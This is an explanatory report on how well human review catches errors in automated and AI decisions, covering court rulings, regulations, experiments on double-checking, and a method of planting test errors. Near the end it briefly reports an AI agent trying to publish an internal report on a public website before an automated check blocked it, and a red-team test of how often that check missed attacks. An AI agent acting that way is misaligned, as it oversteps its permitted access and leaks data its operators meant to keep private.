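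In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on the credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German company. Banks made the lending decisions, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that they refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

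A bank might follow nearly every score because the scores are accurate, just as a careful user accepts most answers from a reliable chatbot. That accuracy would not help the bank under this test, which concerns how much the score determines the decision, not whether the decision is right.

A much larger case leaves open how much human review is enough. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic suspensions and deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

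Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

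The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* lists the main conditions. The reviewer must see each decision while it can still be changed, have the power to change it, understand the system and its limits, and consider the relevant facts.

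*Meaningful human involvement*, from the regulator ICO, reports that employers often fell short of this. Most of those it examined thought their hiring software only supported decisions made by people, but managers were often unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In the ICO's example, software grades candidates red, amber or green, and a manager studies the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicks the button.

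Under this system, the candidates who most need a second look, those the software wrongly marked red, are the least likely to get one. If the employer claims that a manager reviewed such a candidate's application, it may also deny her the right to contest the decision under the new safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions. Employers therefore have an incentive to overstate how much their managers check.

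### Medical software in the United States

American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly because a clinician can check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device.

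Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must display, analyse or print medical information. It must support clinicians' decisions without replacing or directing their judgement. And its maker must intend it to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

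The FDA explains how it interprets this last criterion in non-binding guidance from January 2026, available in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The agency recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software and what data they used. It also recommends that the software show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

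The FDA recognises that people can't always check what software tells them. It warns in its guidance that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. Clinicians are unlikely to have time to review a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, so the FDA doesn't exempt software for these decisions from medical device regulation. For example, software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said exactly which decisions are time-critical.

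Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that clinicians with more time may also miss errors if a recommendation is hard to verify. The FDA's criterion concerns what the company intends clinicians to be able to do, and the company doesn't have to show that they catch errors. The guidance says only that some developers may need to test whether their design meets the criterion.

The other criteria don't consistently separate software that is easy to check from software that isn't. AI that reads mammograms is still regulated as a medical device, although the radiologist can see the same image. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and test results may be exempt, although checking a diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. Congress may have had other reasons for treating images differently.

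In its guidance, the FDA also prefers software that offers several options to software that gives one specific answer, though it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. A list leaves the choice to the clinician, but it may not help her notice when every option is wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, which included few wrong diagnoses, a list seemed to make noticing this harder.

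### Disclaimers in court

Chatbot companies often make users responsible for checking answers. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, tell users to evaluate answers for accuracy before using or sharing them, and not to treat them as a sole source of truth. Such warnings seem to do little to change how people behave, but they can affect who is liable for a mistake.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a disclaimer helped the company defeat a defamation claim. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The lawsuit contained no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the chatbot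 had said it couldn't open the link the journalist gave it, and he had a copy of the real complaint. He soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it.

The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any loss for which he could recover damages. So OpenAI could have won without the disclaimer, and the ruling doesn't show that a warning would protect a company whose user believed a false answer and was harmed by it.

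A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that a customer should have checked a chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give refunds for travel that had already taken place, and Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct policy there. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

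The tribunal's view fits the browsing records, in which people rarely opened the sources behind an AI answer. But the case concerned a link, not a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. The two decisions also involved different law, since Walters sued over what a chatbot told someone else about him, while Moffatt had relied on what a company told him about its own prices. The decisions suggest that a warning may protect the maker of a general chatbot more than a business whose chatbot answers questions about its own products, but neither binds courts elsewhere.

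### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies, that requiring a person to check an AI system can do harm if that person catches few errors. Such rules are common. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), citing Green's work, lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in automated decisions.

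Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies don't fix flawed algorithms, but they reassure officials and the public, so governments adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem too unreliable or unfair to use. When an algorithm harms someone, the agency that used it and the company that sold it can point out that a person had the final say.

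In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to the use of a risk score in his sentencing because the company that made the software kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify using a score that neither the judge nor the defendant could fully examine.

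Whether an oversight rule does harm depends on what the government would do without it. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly deny benefits to 100 people and reviewers would catch 20 of the mistakes, leaving 80. Officials working without the algorithm would wrongly deny benefits to 50. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, without review, the rule prevents 20 wrongful denials. But if officials would still be making the decisions had the rule not made the algorithm seem safe, the rule leads to 30 more. Green gives good reasons to expect the second outcome in some cases, but it is hard to show how common those cases are.

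Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects. Under his proposal, the public would then be able to review and approve these plans before the agency starts using the system.

### Who gets the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

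One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled the operators because it showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. Elish argues that accounts of the accident blamed the operators too much and the control system's design too little.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that the driver's inattention caused the crash, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among the people monitoring its cars.

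Elish's argument doesn't apply to everyone who fails to check. A lawyer who filed a brief without looking up its citations had the time and means to find the invented cases, so it is fair to hold that lawyer responsible. It is much less fair to blame an employee who has only a few seconds for each of several hundred approvals. An employer that sets such a workload makes the failure likely, even if it tells employees to read everything carefully.

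### Reasons for oversight besides catching errors

Catching errors is only one purpose of human oversight, so a low detection rate is a limited argument against it. Another purpose is accountability, which requires someone to explain a decision and answer for it. A named official who can reverse a decision gives the person affected someone to question. Naming an official answers Elish's objection only if that official also has enough time, information and authority to make the decision properly, and if the organisation remains responsible for the system it chose.

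Oversight also lets people contest decisions, as Uber's drivers wanted to. Someone who hears an appeal may catch errors that a routine reviewer would miss, partly because the driver can supply facts that the software lacked. Mistakes are also more common among appealed decisions than among decisions overall. Suppose Uber deactivated 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly deactivated drivers appealed, along with a tenth of the others, about 21% of the 120 appeals would be justified, compared with 5% of all the deactivations. Wolfe's experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the 25 wrongly deactivated drivers who did not appeal would get no help.

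A third reason is dignity. Some people think it is wrong for a machine alone to judge a person, even if it judges accurately. A human can listen to an explanation, show mercy or recognise that a rule does not suit the case. French law reflected a similar concern as early as 1978, when it barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly interpret the AI Act's focus on automation bias as a choice to accept some human errors so that people keep making the decisions.

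These purposes require the reviewer to pay attention, though not to catch any particular share of errors. The manager who glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them gave them no hearing and could not have explained why they were unsuitable. These purposes also matter more in some settings than in others. Dignity and the right to contest a decision are important when an employer rejects an applicant, but they give a programmer little reason to approve an AI agent's file deletions one by one, because that check is mainly meant to prevent damage.

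## How can a deployer tell how many errors human review stops?

A deployer can often comply with these laws without knowing how many errors its reviewers stop. It can work this out from five numbers. Suppose a bank's AI writes 10,000 answers a month to customers' questions, and staff review some of them before they go out. The numbers are:

- *e*, the share of answers the AI gets wrong
- *r*, the share of answers that staff review
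- *d*, the chance that a reviewer notices a wrong answer
- *k*, the chance that she then corrects it properly
- *f*, the chance that a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one

The share of wrong answers that reach customers is then:

e(1 − rdk) + (1 − e)rf

The first part is the AI's errors that survive review, and the second is the new errors that reviewers add.

Suppose e is 5%, r is 30%, d is 50%, k is 90% and f is 2%. The AI writes 500 wrong answers. Reviewers see 150 of them, recognize 75 as wrong and correct about 67. They also see 2,850 right answers and change 57 of them to wrong ones. Customers still get about 490 wrong answers, an error rate of 4.9%. The bank has paid for 3,000 reviews and reduced the number of wrong answers by about ten.

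The table shows what happens if the bank changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Wrong answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 490 |
| Reviewers properly correct every error they notice | 482 |
| Staff review every answer | 465 |
| Reviewers never spoil a right answer | 433 |
| Reviewers notice every error they see | 422 |
| Staff still review 30%, but these include 80% of the errors | 372 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 275 |

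Reviewing everything more than triples the work but prevents only 25 more errors, because reviewers also change more right answers to wrong ones. Choosing more accurately which answers to review prevents far more errors. A more accurate AI would help most, though people may notice a smaller share of its errors when errors are rarer.

Review reduces errors only if edk is greater than (1 − e)f, however many answers staff review. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI has to be wrong more than about 4.3% of the time for review to help. If its error rate fell to 2%, the same review would raise the number of wrong answers from 200 to 232. The bank might still want the review if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the reviewers', since the formula counts all errors equally.

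Noticing errors and correcting them matter equally, because the formula multiplies d by k. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible mistakes in American food-benefit payments and staff correct them. Review of the AI's flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target when the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%. It also brought 17 to their target when staff corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, instead of 80%.

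### Why a second reviewer may add little

Two reviewers who each notice half of the errors will together notice fewer than 75% if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the bank's errors are easy, and any reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each one, while the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. One reviewer notices 50% of all the errors. Two notice 99% of the easy errors but only 19% of the hard ones, or 59% altogether. The second reviewer may also change right answers to wrong ones.

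People may also check less when they know someone else is checking. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their jobs was to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw data. People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who shared the job with a partner checked 85 each. Together, partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked 112, independently of the other, they would have covered about 137.

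The system in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments. Each person who shared the job found 25% fewer failures than a person working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people sharing the job expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as a person working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

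Evidence from workplaces is limited but similar. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside healthcare, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results in hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine. It notes that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

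If the bank uses two reviewers, they should work separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

### Would the AI do better alone?

Reviewers can correct many errors and still leave the bank with worse results than the AI would get alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

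People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, they gained 0.19, which could be due to chance.

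When people were better at the task than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so involving them cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

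These experiments mostly predate chatbots, but an October 2026 update on generative AI found the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some misreadings of the papers may remain.

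The experiments varied so much that the bank can't use these averages to estimate how well its own reviewers do. It could have experts grade three sets of answers to the same questions, written by the AI alone, by staff alone and by the AI with staff review. This would show whether review helps. If it doesn't, the bank would still need to find out whether reviewers miss errors, fail to correct them or change right answers to wrong ones.

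### How airports measure detection

The bank knows what share of answers its staff review, and experts can estimate the AI's error rate by grading a random sample. But the bank can't calculate the detection rate from its records of reviewers' corrections, because they omit the errors reviewers missed.

Airports have the same problem with X-ray screening, because real bombs are extremely rare. Many use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button. The system then shows whether the threat was a planted image, and if it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. A message also appears when an officer misses a planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

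The planted images also give officers regular feedback and show them threats more often, which should help them stay alert. At many airports, officers whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past security. Officers who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measured skill. But officers found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. An airport that assumed its officers catch real threats at the same rate as planted images would overestimate how many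 they catch.

### Planting errors in AI outputs

The bank could adapt this method as follows:

1. Collect real errors from complaints and expert grading, and create planted errors of the same types in roughly the same proportions. Include answers that leave out something important.
2. Have an expert confirm that each planted answer is wrong, and that a reviewer could discover this with the information she has.
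3. Mix the planted answers at random into the ordinary queue, along with answers an expert has confirmed are right. Tell staff that tests take place but not which answers are tests.
4. Record whether the reviewer notices each error, whether she corrects it properly and whether she spoils any of the right answers.
5. Withdraw every planted answer before it can reach a customer, and show the reviewer the result.
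6. Have experts grade a random sample of real answers after review, and compare the error rate with the one the formula predicts.

Confirmed right answers matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both how often reviewers missed errors and how often they objected to right answers. Twelve people with teaching experience examined an AI's ratings of educational videos, including 26 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the right ratings. At those rates, if the AI had been wrong 5% of the time, only about one objection in five would have been justified. An objection spoils a right answer only if the reviewer then changes it, so f could be well below 10%.

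The detection rate also depends on the size of the errors. In a study by Dong and colleagues, which used a five-point scale, reviewers noticed 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The bank could therefore raise or lower its measured detection rate by planting easier or harder errors.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers notice a share d of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

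1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

Suppose the bank plants 100 errors and reviewers notice 50. The detection rate is 50%, with an interval from 40% to 60%. In the example above, this range would put the error rate after review between 5.0% and 4.8%, so the bank could not be sure that review helped. Planting 400 errors would halve the margin, to about five percentage points either way. If planted errors made up 2% of the 3,000 answers that staff review each month, the bank would need nearly two months to plant 100 and more than six to plant 400.

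The rate at which reviewers spoil right answers can be even more important to estimate precisely. If they spoiled 6 of 300 confirmed right answers, the estimate would be 2%, with an interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With the original 50% detection rate, the error rate after review could then be from 4.5% to 5.6%.

These samples are large enough to measure a team's detection rate but too small to measure each member's. A reviewer who noticed 5 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 81%. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 planted images per officer to tell strong performers from weak ones moderately well, and several hundred before the scores were reliable enough to affect someone's job.

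### What can go wrong with planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of finding real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screening officers to assess 600 planted images. The officers judged 34% of them to have visual flaws or show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who looks for these flaws could get a high score and still miss a real gun. Similarly, a bank reviewer might notice that planted answers have a different writing style or always contain a wrong number.

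Planted errors also become less useful as people get used to them. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers' scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding threats or had seen the same images too often. The bank should keep replacing its planted errors, especially the ones nearly everyone notices. Linking pay to the results would give reviewers a stronger reason to look for signs of a test.

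Planting errors takes time from real work and changes how reviewers work. If the AI were wrong once in 1,000 answers and the bank planted errors in 2% of the queue, reviewers would see about 20 times as many errors as before. They would probably be more alert, so the measured detection rate would apply only while the testing continued, which may be a good reason to continue it.

### What to do when detection is low

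The bank could review fewer answers, choosing those with the most at stake or the highest chance of error. This gives reviewers more time for each answer, but any error in the rest will reach customers. The bank could use the AI's stated confidence to decide which answers to skip. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on financial documents by setting a confidence cut-off on some cases and applying it to others. Staff would have had to review 49% of the output to keep errors at or below 1%. The limit held in 17 of 20 tests, assuming reviewers corrected every error in the output they reviewed. But when the AI summarised long documents, its confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones.

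Making checks quicker is better for tasks where errors could be anywhere. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take up, much as an individual user might. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. The worker would let errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI got 2% or 20% of them wrong, because she would check a better AI's drafts for less time. Halving the time it takes to find an error would halve that percentage. However, this worker knows the AI's error rate and cares about missed errors even if someone else has to deal with them. Real reviewers may do neither, and some would treat a link to the evidence as reassurance instead of opening it.

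Automated checks don't get tired, and they can look for errors that people miss. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Several different checks may work better than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, so combining the systems might also have produced many unjustified objections.

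A deployer has to test automated checks with planted errors too. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with simulated attacks, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

If errors are hard to notice in advance, the bank can make them easier to undo. It could hold a transfer for a day, or keep the old version of a record that an AI agent changes. This protects customers even when the reviewer misses the error, but only if somebody notices it in time. It also slows the work down, and some actions can't be undone. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automated check blocked the attempt.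 If it hadn't, deleting the report afterwards would not have erased copies people had already made.

If none of this brings the error rate low enough, the bank can decide not to use AI for the task. Ahuja argues that AI isn't worth using when checking an answer costs nearly as much as working it out. But staff make mistakes too, so the bank should compare the error rate after review with the staff's error rate without AI. If staff would get 6% of the answers wrong, giving up an AI system with a 4.9% error rate would leave customers with more wrong answers. If staff would get 3% wrong, using the AI system would mean accepting more errors in exchange for faster or cheaper answers.

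Where the AI does better without reviewers and the law allows it, the bank could drop routine review instead. It would need strong evidence that the AI was accurate enough. For the bank to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of answers were wrong, experts would have to grade about 352 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. They would need to repeat the test when the AI or the questions changed.
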